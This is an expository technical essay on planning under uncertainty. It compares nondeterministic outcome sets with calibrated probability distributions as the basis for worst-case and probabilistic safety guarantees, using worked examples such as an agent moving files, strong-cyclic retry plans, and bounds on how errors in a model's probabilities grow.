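# Outcome sets and calibrated probabilities: what safety guarantees require of an agent's world model

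## World models and the two kinds of guarantee

A world model is an agent's description of what each of its actions may lead to in each state of the world. An agent that plans, such as a warehouse robot or a disk-cleanup program, uses this model to compare courses of action before acting, so a claim that its plan is safe can be no more reliable than the model. A worst-case guarantee ("this plan never destroys the only copy of a file") needs a model that lists every possible outcome. A probabilistic guarantee ("this plan fails at most once in a thousand runs") also needs the likelihoods to be right, or nearly right. Planning researchers have built systems around both kinds of guarantee since the early 1990s, and neither kind has replaced the other.

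### States, actions and outcomes

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, defines a state as a description of the system at one point in time and an action as an event that the agent brings about to change the state. The survey also makes the usual Markov assumption that the present state holds everything about the past that affects what happens next. One of its examples is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it gets there 90 percent of the time and otherwise stays where it is.

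A modeller can describe the robot's move in two ways. The outcome set, F(s,a), contains every next state that action a may produce in state s, without their probabilities. Here it is {next room, same room}. The outcome distribution, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s', which here is 0.9 for the next room and 0.1 for the same room. A model that has a distribution for every state and action is a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

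The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero, so any distribution gives an outcome set. The probabilities can't be recovered from that set, because {next room, same room} is the outcome set both for a robot that fails to leave the room one time in ten and for one that fails nine times in ten.

Often there are no probabilities to discard. In planning, a model that lists outcomes without probabilities is called "nondeterministic". *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, gives the example of a harbour worker parking an item that has just come off a ship. The item ends up in the first parking area, in the second, or in a transit area if both are full. The model is usable without any record of how often the parking areas fill up. *9.2.2 Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (LaValle, 2020), part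 of a textbook on planning, explains the difference using "nature", which means whatever the robot does not control. Both robots have to know what nature can do, but the robot with an outcome set thinks "I have no idea what nature will do", while the robot with a distribution has been observing nature and keeping statistics.

An outcome set is complete if it contains every outcome that can occur, even if it also contains some that can't. The extra outcomes don't invalidate a worst-case guarantee, but they can make the agent give up good options. LaValle (2020), in *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, gives the example of a sonar that measures the distance to a wall but occasionally misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. A complete set has to include that error, however rare it is, which may make the sonar useless to a worst-case planner. If the modeller leaves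 the error out, the planner can use the sonar again, but its performance is no longer guaranteed.

### The two guarantees

The agent follows a policy π, a rule that picks an action for each state, and must stay out of the set B of bad states. The horizon H is the number of steps the guarantee covers, and sₜ is the state after t steps.

The worst-case guarantee is:

for every sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each sₜ₊₁ ∈ F(sₜ, π(sₜ)): sₜ ∉ B for all t ≤ H.

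In plain words, the agent stays out of trouble for H steps whichever of the modelled outcomes occur.

The probabilistic guarantee is:

Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t ≤ H) ≤ δ.

This means the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in H steps is at most δ, which is 0.001 for "at most once in a thousand runs". The planner computes this probability from P(s'|s,a). Both formulas have counterparts for reaching a goal, in which the agent reaches it either certainly or with at least a stated probability. A plan is strong if it reaches its goal in a bounded number of steps whichever modelled outcomes occur.

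LaValle (2020), in *10.1.1 Model Definition*, gives a number-line example in which a worst-case guarantee is available under one model but not under another. A robot starts at 100 and must reach −1, 0 or 1. At each step it moves two units to the left, and nature then shifts it by −1, 0 or 1. The robot therefore moves left by one to three units per step, which is too little to jump over the three adjacent goals, so it is certain to arrive within 100 steps. If the robot can instead move only one unit per step and nature can shift it by any integer from −2 to 2, nature could keep pushing it away from the goals forever, and no plan guarantees arrival in the worst case. But if each of the five shifts has probability 1/5, the robot has some chance of arriving, and a planner can look for the policy that maximizes that chance.

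LaValle gives an example of why the worst-case rule has a reputation for absurdity. A friend offers either one euro or a cheque for 1,000 euros that might bounce. A planner following the rule takes the euro, even if the friend is rich and careful with money. LaValle adds that a planner using probabilities would make the same choice if it gave the bounce a probability of, for example, 0.999999, and he asks what could justify such a number. This seems a fair objection to using the rule to choose between prizes. It is weaker against using the rule for a guarantee, because someone can ask for a plan that survives the worst outcome without thinking that outcome likely.

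### Moving a thousand files

Suppose a software agent has to move 1,000 files from one disk to another. Moving a file directly has the outcome set {moved, lost}, because the file may be in neither place if something interrupts the move halfway. Copying the file, verifying the copy, and only then deleting the original has the outcome set {copied, not copied and original intact}.

Take "no file is lost" as the requirement. The outcome set alone rules out the direct move, because "lost" is in it, and the agent needs to know nothing more. The same kind of check clears the second method. "Lost" is not among its outcomes, so no run of bad luck over 1,000 files, or over a million, can produce it. (This takes for granted that the set is complete. If the verification step sometimes passes a corrupt copy, "lost" belongs in the second set too.)

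A guarantee based on probabilities could permit the direct move. Suppose the move loses a file once in ten million times, and that losses are independent. The chance of losing at least one of 1,000 files is then 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in ten thousand, which is within a limit of one in a thousand. This permission is useful if the disk has no room for second copies. With a loss rate of one in a hundred thousand, the chance rises to about 1 percent, and the same limit forbids the move. The outcome set is {moved, lost} in both cases, so the agent cannot use it to determine whether the move meets the limit.

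Copy-verify-delete has no worst-case guarantee that all 1,000 files arrive, because every attempt to copy a file may fail. But suppose each attempt succeeds 99 percent of the time, again independently, and the agent tries up to three times per file. Then the chance that at least one file is left behind is just under one in a thousand. The same plan can therefore have a worst-case guarantee against losing files and a probabilistic guarantee that they all arrive.

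### Chance, ignorance and calibration

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance, which more data can reduce. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate both with a car. There is aleatoric uncertainty about the car's speed because, even when accelerated with the same force, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time, owing to many small effects that nobody can realistically track. If engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, and a better scale would reduce it.

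Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10 percent of the days for which she announced a 10 percent chance of rain, on about half of her 50 percent days, and so on. Researchers have also defined stricter forms. A probabilistic guarantee requires the world model's probabilities to be calibrated in some such sense. Otherwise, δ describes the model and may be a poor guide to how often the plan fails.

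Trustworthy probabilities ordinarily come from statistics of past observations, as Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) say in *Probabilistic Representation and Acting*. LaValle explains that this assumes the robot has observed nature over many trials and that nature will keep behaving as it did. He also shows that the best action can depend on the probabilities. In a problem with three actions and three possible moves by nature, the second action has the lowest expected cost if nature's moves have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, but the first does if the probabilities are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10. The worst-case choice is the first action in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the probabilities. A robot with no data could still assign equal probabilities to all of nature's moves, but LaValle calls conclusions drawn that way dangerous.

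### How planning research came to have both models

Early planning programs, such as STRIPS in 1971, needed neither model, because their designers assumed that every action had one predictable result. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies*, list the assumptions behind such planners: the starting conditions are fully known, actions have exactly the predicted effects, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. David Warren wrote about conditional plans as early as 1976, but most of the work on relaxing these assumptions dates from the early 1990s.

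The first wave listed possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Goldman and Boddy (2013), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, a 1994 paper with a later online edition, describe these systems as treating uncertainty as disjunction, meaning that one outcome or another will happen and the planner has no information about which is likelier. Peot and Smith's 1992 planner, CNLP, is a good example. In its standard problem, a skier checks whether the road to a resort called Snowbird is clear. The check has two possible outcomes, so the plan splits into two branches. Each branch gets its own copy of the goal, and the planner has to find a way to reach the goal in both. If the road is closed, the skier drives to Park City instead.

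Pryor and Collins's planner, Cassandra, belongs to the same family. An action in Cassandra can have an effect that depends on an "unknown" condition, such as a drinks machine that sometimes keeps the money without dispensing a drink. Cassandra does not need a model of why this happens, although a planner with such a model might predict the failure exactly. Instead, it must prepare for every possible outcome. To open a safe whose combination has yet to be found, for example, it builds a plan with a separate branch for every possible combination. Pryor and Collins acknowledge that Cassandra's plans may fail if the modeller has not specified all the possible outcomes.

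*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes BURIDAN, a planner that takes a probability threshold from the user and looks for a sequence of actions whose chance of reaching the goal is at least that high. In the paper's example, a robot must pick up a block with a gripper that is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper succeeds 95 percent of the time and a wet one 50 percent, so grabbing the block works with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, which is below the user's threshold of 0.9. BURIDAN adds a step that dries a wet gripper 80 percent of the time. This raises the probability that the gripper is dry to 0.94 and the probability that the plan works to 0.923, so BURIDAN stops. A planner that had only the outcome sets could never have stopped, because the gripper may miss whether it is wet or dry, and so no fixed number of attempts guarantees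 that the robot ends up holding the block.

A robot following a BURIDAN plan carried out the whole sequence of actions without observing the results. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) introduced a successor, C-BURIDAN, which added noisy sensors and branching plans but still judged a plan by its probability of reaching the goal.

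Goldman and Boddy independently arrived at nearly the same idea, which they called epsilon-safe planning. The user sets a tolerable risk ε, and the planner looks for a branching plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. They place this approach between planners that list outcomes without likelihoods and full decision-theoretic planning, which assigns every outcome a utility (a measure of how desirable it is) and maximises expected utility. Goldman and Boddy regard decision-theoretic planning as right in an ideal sense, but they doubt that anyone can yet turn a planner's goals into utilities without human help. Their model is the engineering of risky systems, where the customer typically specifies a bound on failures over some period of use rather than utilities. They also expect probabilities to reduce the planner's work, since it can ignore branches too unlikely to matter.

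Goldman and Boddy return to the skier to show what probabilities add. A blizzard has probability 0.1. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so the road to Snowbird is clear with probability 0.9091. Adding Park City as a fallback raises the chance of skiing by less than one percentage point, to about 0.92, because the same blizzard can close both roads. If the roads closed independently, the chance would be about 0.99. A user who had set ε at 0.05 would therefore accept the plan if the calculation assumed independence and reject it if the calculation included the shared blizzard, although both calculations give each road the same chance of being clear. For a very keen skier, Goldman and Boddy suggest a flight to Switzerland. The thousand files have the same problem as the roads, since a failing disk can lose many of them at once.

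Comparing the two approaches, Pryor and Collins judged probabilistic planning "both more and less powerful" than their own, because it can use likelihoods but can't work without them. They give the example of an old puzzle in which one of two packages contains a bomb and dunking a package in the toilet makes it safe. The probabilistic planner C-BURIDAN requires an assumed probability for each package, and the assumption may be wrong. The example supports their objection only weakly, since dunking both packages works whatever the probabilities are. But the objection has lasted, and three decades later Nau gives two reasons for planning without probabilities. They may not be available, or the agent may need a policy that works for every possible outcome.

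## How a worst-case guarantee uses the outcome set

A planner can find a strong plan by working backwards from the goal. It starts with the set of goal states and adds every state in which some action has all its outcomes inside the set, recording that action as the one to take there. The larger set may allow other states to qualify, so the planner repeats this step until there are no more states to add. If the starting state is in the final set, the recorded actions are a strong plan.

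Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, presented an automatic procedure for finding strong plans and built it into a planner called MBP. In symbols, with T₀ as the set of goal states, each round computes

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ {s : F(s,a) ⊆ Tᵢ for some action a available in s}.

The agent reaches the goal in at most i steps from any state that joins the set in round i, whichever modelled outcomes occur. If the final set excludes the starting state, no strong plan exists. Every action in an excluded state has at least one outcome outside the set, since otherwise the state would have joined. Such an outcome could occur every time, and then the agent would never reach the goal.

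The robot on the number line shows why the planner has to work with whole sets. It moves two units per step, nature shifts it by up to one, and the goals are −1, 0 and 1. LaValle (2020), in *Backprojections*, works out the first round, which adds 2 and −2. From 2, a move to the left ends at −1, 0 or 1, so the robot is certain to hit one of the three goals, though it can't be certain of hitting 0 in particular. Each later round adds one more number on each side, so the set reaches 100 in round 99. In a harder version, the robot moves one unit and nature shifts it by up to two. Every move then has five possible results, and only three numbers are goals, so the first round adds nothing and the planner stops.

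### The computation on the file example

Each of the thousand files starts on the old disk, and the goal is "moved", meaning that the file is only on the new disk. The first round adds the state in which the original and a verified copy both exist, because deleting the original leads only to "moved". The second round adds nothing, so there is no strong plan. Moving the file directly can end in "lost", copying it can leave it where it was, and neither of those states is in the set.

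A weaker goal does have one. Suppose the agent may try to copy the file three times and must then report it to a person, leaving the original intact. If "reported" also counts as a goal state, the computation runs like this:

| Round | State that joins | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | moved; reported | none |
| 1 | original and verified copy both exist | delete the original |
| 1 | original only, no attempts left | report the file |
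| 2 | original only, one attempt left | copy and verify |
| 3 | original only, two attempts left | copy and verify |
| 4 | original only, three attempts left | copy and verify |

Each file takes at most four steps, so a thousand files take at most 4,000. The agent may report only after three failures. Without this rule, the starting state would join in round 1, and the planner would hand all thousand files to a person, because that takes one step per file instead of a worst case of four.

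To guarantee only that the agent avoids bad states, the planner runs a mirror image of this computation. It starts with every state outside B, removes each state where every action has some outcome outside the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. If "lost" is the only bad state, the planner keeps all the others (once the file has moved, the agent can wait). The agent can therefore keep copying for any number of steps without risking the file, even though no strong plan guarantees that the file will move.

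Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, run the backward computation on the harbour problem, with the two gates as goals. The planner works back through the transit areas next to the gates, the two parking areas, the transit area for items left without a parking space, and the dock. It reaches the ship in round 5.

Larger problems have too many states to list, since n yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ states. MBP therefore represents sets of states as logical formulas. The formula "the car is undamaged" covers half of all states, however many other facts there are. In the planning language of *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026), an additional true fact never makes a state harder to solve, so the planner stores only the smallest solvable states. Neither method removes the underlying difficulty, because strong planning from a compact description is EXPTIME-complete,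 which means that on the hardest problems any method needs time exponential in the size of the description.

### Why the guarantee carries over to the real world

So far the guarantee concerns only modelled outcomes. Let R(s,a) be the set of next states that can really follow action a in state s, whatever happened earlier. Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and follows π, and suppose that

R(s, π(s)) ⊆ F(s, π(s)) for every state s that π can reach in the model.

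Then every real execution of π is also a modelled execution.

The proof is by induction. Both kinds of execution begin in s₀. Suppose the first t steps of a real execution match those of a modelled one. Then sₜ is a state that π can reach in the model, so the assumption applies to it. The next real state lies in R(sₜ, π(sₜ)), and therefore in F(sₜ, π(sₜ)), so the first t + 1 steps also match a modelled execution. Every real execution therefore matches a modelled one, so any claim that holds for all modelled executions, such as "no file is lost" or "the job ends within 4,000 steps", also holds for all real ones.

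The assumption contains no probabilities, so the modeller doesn't need to know them. It also doesn't specify whether failures occur singly or together. Aminof and colleagues define an environment as a function that determines each outcome from the whole history, and a strong plan has to succeed against every such function. A disk that breaks at file 300 and fails every copy from then on is one of these environments, and the three-attempt plan still leaves every file moved or reported. Goldman and Boddy's skier had to know whether one blizzard could close both roads, but a strong plan that covers all four combinations of open and closed roads works either way.

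The proof assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, because the agent looks up its next action by state. If the agent mistakes a corrupt copy for a good one, it will follow the wrong line of the plan.

The outcome sets have to be complete only for the actions the plan takes in the states it can reach. In Nau (2019), *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, a plan for the harbour never uses the action "back", so the outcome set for "back" could be badly wrong without affecting the guarantee. The file plan copies, deletes or reports in a total of five states, so someone checking it has to examine five outcome sets and can ignore the one for the direct move, which the plan doesn't use.

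This offers limited reassurance, because the planner chooses the plan using the same model. Suppose the modeller forgot to list "lost" among the outcomes of the direct move. The starting state would then join in round 1, with the direct move as its recorded action, and the planner would never consider copying. Omitting a bad outcome makes an action look better, so the planner is more likely to choose it. It seems sensible to recheck the sets for the plan the planner finds, and to plan again if any of them is incomplete.

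### Surplus outcomes and missing outcomes

Listing an outcome that can't really occur never makes a strong plan unsafe, because the proof only requires the modelled set to contain every real outcome. But extra outcomes make F(s,a) larger and the condition F(s,a) ⊆ Tᵢ harder to satisfy, so the final set can only stay the same or shrink.

The effect of adding an outcome to the set depends on the outcome. If copying might also leave a partial copy beside the intact original, the plan needs another branch to clean it up, but little else changes. Ghallab and colleagues have a version of the harbour problem in which unloading may damage the car. If the goal is an undamaged car at a gate, including that outcome rules out every strong plan, because unloading is the only thing the agent can do with a car on a ship. This is true even if the port has never damaged a car. Including more outcomes can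 also make the set very large. Nau points out that an action that can cause any combination of k effects has 2ᵏ outcomes, or 1,024 for ten effects.

When there is no strong plan, the agent can fall back on what Aminof and colleagues call a best-effort policy. A policy is best-effort if no other policy reaches the goal in all the same environments and at least one more. Such a policy always exists. One way to build it is to follow a strong plan from every state that has one and, in all other states, to take actions that reach the goal if the outcomes are favourable.

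A best-effort policy does not guarantee safety, though. In the file example, if "moved" is the only goal, the direct move is a best-effort choice, since in some environments it works while every attempt to copy fails. A layer-by-layer construction even selects it over copying, because the direct move can reach the goal in one step and copying needs two. A planner that must not lose files has to exclude the direct move first, using the computation for avoiding bad states.

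A missing outcome is a different sort of error. Suppose the verification step occasionally passes a corrupt copy, and the modeller didn't list this outcome. When it does, the agent deletes the original and the file is lost, even though the planner proved the plan safe. The proof is the same whether verification fails once in ten copies or once in a billion, and the model contains no number that could be used to estimate the damage.

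An omitted outcome doesn't always break the guarantee, because the planner records an action for every state in its final set, including states the agent would never reach if the model were complete. Suppose parking an item can also leave it in a transit area next to a gate, and the modeller left this out. That state is in the final set, so the agent has a recorded action for it and carries on. A guarantee of avoiding bad states holds as long as every real outcome stays inside the final set, whether or not the model lists it. With a strong plan, an unlisted outcome inside the set can set the agent back, so the bound on the number of steps may fail, but the agent still reaches the goal if this happens only finitely many times. If an unlisted outcome falls outside the set, as the corrupt copy does, nothing in the model helps the agent.

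### Measurements with no largest error

LaValle's sonar, which occasionally gives infinite readings, shows how hard it can be to write a complete list of outcomes. LaValle says the sensor's specifications may suggest a neat bound on the error, but reflections sometimes cause extremely large errors, so any finite bound leaves out something that really happens. A modeller using probabilities can easily handle this by allowing huge errors and giving them tiny probabilities.

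The sonar example is a serious objection for measured quantities, which often have no natural maximum. It is a weaker one for operations such as copying a file, which a careful designer can restrict to a few distinguishable results. Even with the sonar, the robot can recognise an infinite reading and measure again, although a reflection may produce a wrong number that looks ordinary.

### What the bouncing cheque shows

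The planner that takes one euro rather than a cheque for 1,000 acts as if the cheque were almost certain to bounce. LaValle argues more generally that for virtually any worst-case decision, one can find a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing data) that leads to the same decision. He therefore regards worst-case analysis as a special case of probabilistic analysis, with a prior that needs justifying like any other.

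A person who always follows the worst-case rule behaves like someone with a very pessimistic prior, so "I made no assumptions about probability" is a weak defence of the choice.

But this prior depends on the robot's action and goal. LaValle lets nature move after the robot and puts nearly all the probability on whichever outcome is worst for the chosen action. On the number line, nature would almost always push in the direction opposite to the robot's move. If the robot's goal changed, the worst outcomes would change, and so would the prior. Real frequencies don't depend on the robot's goal, so it would be odd to read this prior as a belief about them.

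The guarantee also doesn't depend on that prior. LaValle's construction finds one distribution that explains a choice, but a strong plan reaches its goal with probability 1 under every distribution whose support lies inside the modelled sets. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore has to defend the claim that the sets are complete.

### Plans that retry until they succeed

Some sensible plans are not strong. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in lecture slides on planning, give the example of hitting a coconut until it breaks. A strong plan never visits the same state twice, so its length is less than the number of states. But a blow may have no effect on the coconut, so the number of blows has no limit. The agent that keeps copying a file until the copy succeeds also has no limit on its number of attempts.

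*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) gives algorithms for plans of this kind, known as strong-cyclic plans. From every state that a strong-cyclic plan can reach, some sequence of modelled outcomes still leads to the goal. That alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal, since it could miss the coconut for ever even if the model includes every outcome that occurs.

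The guarantee also requires fairness. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) calls a run fair if every state it visits infinitely often is followed infinitely often by each of that state's possible successors. Suppose a fair run of a strong-cyclic plan went on for ever without reaching the goal. Because there are finitely many states, the run would visit at least one of them infinitely often. By fairness, it would also visit that state's successors infinitely often, then their successors, and so on along the path to the goal. The run would therefore reach the goal, which contradicts the supposition.

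Fairness requires no particular probability. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability above zero, the agent will eventually succeed with probability 1, whether the success rate is 99 percent or 0.01 percent. But at the lower rate it would need 10,000 attempts on average, and fairness alone sets no limit on the number of attempts.

When a plan assumes fairness, a surplus outcome can also break a guarantee. Suppose the new disk is full, so copying can't succeed, but the model still lists "copied" as a possible outcome. The modelled set is complete, and every real execution is a modelled one, as in the proof. But the agent retries for ever, because the real execution is one of the unfair runs that the planner ruled out. The guarantee that the file is never lost still holds, but the guarantee that it arrives fails because the model listed an outcome that couldn't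 happen. For a retrying plan, the modeller therefore has to include every bad outcome and also be right that success is possible. Correlation matters again too, since one lasting cause can make every attempt fail.

Rodriguez and colleagues respond by having the modeller specify which actions are fair, instead of having the planner make the same assumption about all of them. The file agent's designer could declare copying over an unreliable network fair and treat every other action as adversarial. The assumptions can also be conditional. For example, a robot that removes blocks from a pile will eventually clear it, as long as it puts blocks back only finitely many times.

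## How a probabilistic guarantee uses the distribution, and how errors in it grow

A planner computes a probabilistic guarantee by working backwards, much as it does for a strong plan. It gives each state a probability of reaching the goal in the remaining steps, instead of building up a set of states, and averages this probability over each action's outcomes. This procedure is value iteration.

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps. V₀(s) is 1 if s is a goal state and 0 otherwise. Goal states keep the value 1, and for every other state each round computes

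Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s'|s,a) · Vₖ(s'),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. The planner records the action that gives the maximum. For a guarantee against failure, it starts with 1 for the states in B and 0 for the rest, and picks the action with the smallest sum. After H rounds, the number for the starting state is the smallest δ that any policy can claim under this model. To check a policy that someone has already chosen, the planner uses that policy's action in each state and skips the comparison.

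*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) distinguishes bounded reachability (reaching the goal within k steps) from unbounded reachability (ever reaching it). Some optimal policy for unbounded reachability chooses each action from the current state alone, but when steps are limited, the best action can also depend on how many remain.

### One file, three attempts

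Suppose an agent has three attempts to get a file onto a new disk. Moving the file directly works with probability 0.9999 and otherwise loses it. Copying, verifying and deleting, treated here as a single step, works with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves the original intact. Value iteration then gives these probabilities of success:

| Attempts left | Move directly now | Copy now | Recorded action |
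|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | move directly |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | copy |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.99999999 | copy |

With two attempts left, for example, copying succeeds on the first with probability 0.99. If it fails, the agent still has its last attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.9999. The total probability of success is therefore 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.999999. The planner will risk losing the file on the last attempt because the goal is "moved", and losing the file counts as the same failure as leaving it behind.

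If the direct move lost 2 percent of files, the planner would copy on the last attempt too. The planner therefore needs the probability of every outcome of every available action, including actions that the final policy never takes. It uses these probabilities to choose the policy and to calculate how likely the policy is to succeed.

Some transition probabilities may not affect the best probability of reaching a goal. If copying may put the file in either of two folders, and the rest of the job is equally likely to succeed from both, how often each folder comes up makes no difference. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) studies when this happens. It identifies states that are never worse than certain others in any model with the same support, so a planner can find them from the outcome sets alone.

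### Errors over a fixed number of steps

Suppose the modelled probabilities are slightly wrong. A standard measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a modelled distribution P and a true distribution Q,

TV(P,Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(s') − Q(s')|,

where A ranges over all sets of outcomes. If a model says that a direct move loses one file in 10,000 and the truth is one in 1,000, the distance is 0.0009.

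If every modelled distribution is within η of the true one, then the claimed probability of failure over H steps is off by at most Hη. To see why, take any policy π. Let fₖ(s) be the modelled probability of entering B within k steps, and let gₖ(s) be the true one. With no steps left the two agree, since both are 1 inside B and 0 outside. Now suppose they differ by at most kη for some k. For a state outside B,

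fₖ₊₁(s) − gₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) · [fₖ(s') − gₖ(s')] + Σ [P(s'|s,π(s)) − Q(s'|s,π(s))] · gₖ(s').

The sum on the left is an average of errors that are each at most kη. The sum on the right is the change in the average of gₖ when P replaces Q. Because gₖ lies between 0 and 1, that change is at most the total variation distance, η. Each additional step therefore adds at most η to the error, so the error over H steps is at most Hη.

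*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses an induction of this kind for probabilities estimated from samples, so the bound holds only with a stated confidence.

The same bound applies to the probability of reaching a goal and to the highest such probability that any policy can achieve. The policy that is best in the model can have a true probability of reaching the goal up to 2Hη below that of the truly best policy, because the model's estimate may be Hη too high for the first and Hη too low for the second.

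If the modelled chance of losing a file is 0.0001 per direct move, the chance of losing at least one file in 1,000 moves is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If the true rate is 0.001 per move, the chance is about 63 percent, so a job that would probably lose no files under the model will probably lose at least one. The gap is about 54 percentage points, and the bound allows up to 1,000 × 0.0009 = 0.9, or 90 percentage points.

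A limit of one failure in a thousand runs of 1,000 steps is far more demanding. Even if the model assigns failure zero probability, the bound supports that limit only if η is at most one in a million, and establishing a loss rate that precisely takes a great many samples.

The bound doesn't require the model's support to be right. Suppose the verification step passes a corrupt copy once in a billion times and the modeller leaves this out. The omission adds a billionth to η, so over 1,000 files the claimed probability is off by at most one in a million. The same omission would void a worst-case proof. But someone still has to know that the missing outcome is rare, and that can't be learned from the model.

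The proof also requires the true distribution to be within η of the modelled one after every possible history. A disk that breaks at file 300 violates this. From then on, every direct move loses its file, so the distance from the model is nearly 1. This is true even if disks break so rarely that the average loss rate equals the modelled rate.

### Without a horizon, small errors can be decisive

The bound Hη grows without limit as H does, so it is useless for a claim such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". A simple example shows that the problem is real and not just a weakness of the proof.

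Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.001, fails permanently with probability 0.001, and otherwise changes nothing, so the agent can try again. Success and permanent failure are equally likely on each attempt, so an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. Now suppose the model omits the failure and adds its probability to "nothing changes". For a single attempt, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one is only 0.001, but the probability of eventual success under the model is 1 instead of 0.5.

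| Attempts allowed | Modelled probability of success | True probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.432 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.500 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.5 |

The error hardly matters over 100 attempts, but it becomes decisive over thousands because each attempt risks an outcome that the planner did not account for.

No value of η above zero, however small, can guarantee a small error in an unlimited claim. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and fails for good with probability q, the agent eventually succeeds with probability p/(p + q). When p and q are both one in a billion, the correct answer is 0.5, even though the model is within a billionth of the truth.

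*Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) gives an even simpler example with two states. In the model, the process stays in the starting state forever and earns nothing. In reality, it moves with probability 1/n per step to another state, where it stays and earns 1 per step. The long-run average payoff is 0 in the model and 1 in reality, however large n is. If the other state were a failure, the probability of eventual failure would be 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

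Planners can limit such errors by discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, prove that under discounting the best achievable value changes by at most a constant times the change in the transition probabilities. *Bounding the difference between the values of robust and non-robust Markov decision problems* considers planning against the worst model within a given distance of a reference model. It shows that the gap between that worst-case value and the value under any one model in the range grows at most in proportion to the distance.

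Solan's proof interprets discounting as a fixed probability λ that the process stops after each step. The process then lasts 1/λ steps on average, and this average serves as a horizon. But discounting is an odd choice for a safety guarantee because it gives less weight to later losses, and losing a file in the tenth year is as bad as losing it in the first.

### Models with the same support

Unlimited claims may still be possible. In a 2003 journal article, Solan proves that if the modelled probabilities approach the true ones while the support stays the same, the modelled long-run value approaches the true value. The theorem covers games between two players with opposed interests, and an agent planning alone is the special case in which the opponent has only one move.

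A theorem about limits doesn't say how accurate a particular model has to be. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, supplies a bound. Take two models with the same support, and let ε be the smallest number for which no transition probability differs between them by a factor of more than 1 + ε. The probabilities of eventually reaching a goal then differ by at most

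(1 + ε)^(2|S|) − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The bound also covers parity objectives, a broad family of requirements about which states a process visits infinitely often.

The retry example shows the idea of the proof. The probability of eventual success, p/(p + q), involves no subtraction. If p and q each change by a factor of at most 1 + ε, then so do the numerator and denominator, and the fraction changes by a factor of at most (1 + ε)². With more states, the numerator and denominator become sums of products of up to |S| probabilities, which is why the exponent is 2|S|. When a model omits the failure, q falls from 0.001 to 0. No finite factor covers that change, so the bound does not apply.

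With ten states and errors of up to 1 percent in each probability, the bound on the total error is 1.01²⁰ − 1, or 22 percentage points. With 1,000 states, keeping the total error below 0.001 requires every probability to be accurate to about one part in two million.

The bound can be very loose for a given problem, but in general it must grow with the number of states. Chatterjee describes a walk along a line of 2n + 1 states that moves left or right with equal probability and stops at either end. A walk that starts in the middle ends at the left with probability ½. If each step goes left with probability ½ + ε instead, that chance rises to about ½ + nε. With 201 states and ε = 0.001, it rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

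The errors in Chatterjee's bound are also relative, so rare outcomes are the hardest to model. An absolute error of 0.0009 is trivial for a probability of 0.5 but makes a loss rate of 0.0001 wrong by a factor of ten. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) likewise bounds the overall error using the errors in individual states, and its bound includes the smallest transition probability.

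It usually also matters whether a policy found by planning in the model will perform well in reality. For an agent planning alone, and for games in which the players take turns, Chatterjee proves that an optimal policy that chooses each action from the current state alone stays nearly optimal in any model with the same support and close enough probabilities. The question is harder when the agent and its opponent move at the same time. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) points out that the near-optimal strategies in Solan's theorem may differ for each nearby model, and lists as an open problem whether a single strategy can work for all of them.

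Some unlimited claims don't require accurate probabilities. Chatterjee cites an earlier result that two games with the same support have the same set of states with value 1. For an agent planning alone, this means that changing the probabilities within a fixed support can't change whether the agent can reach the goal with certainty. Strong-cyclic plans rely on the same fact.

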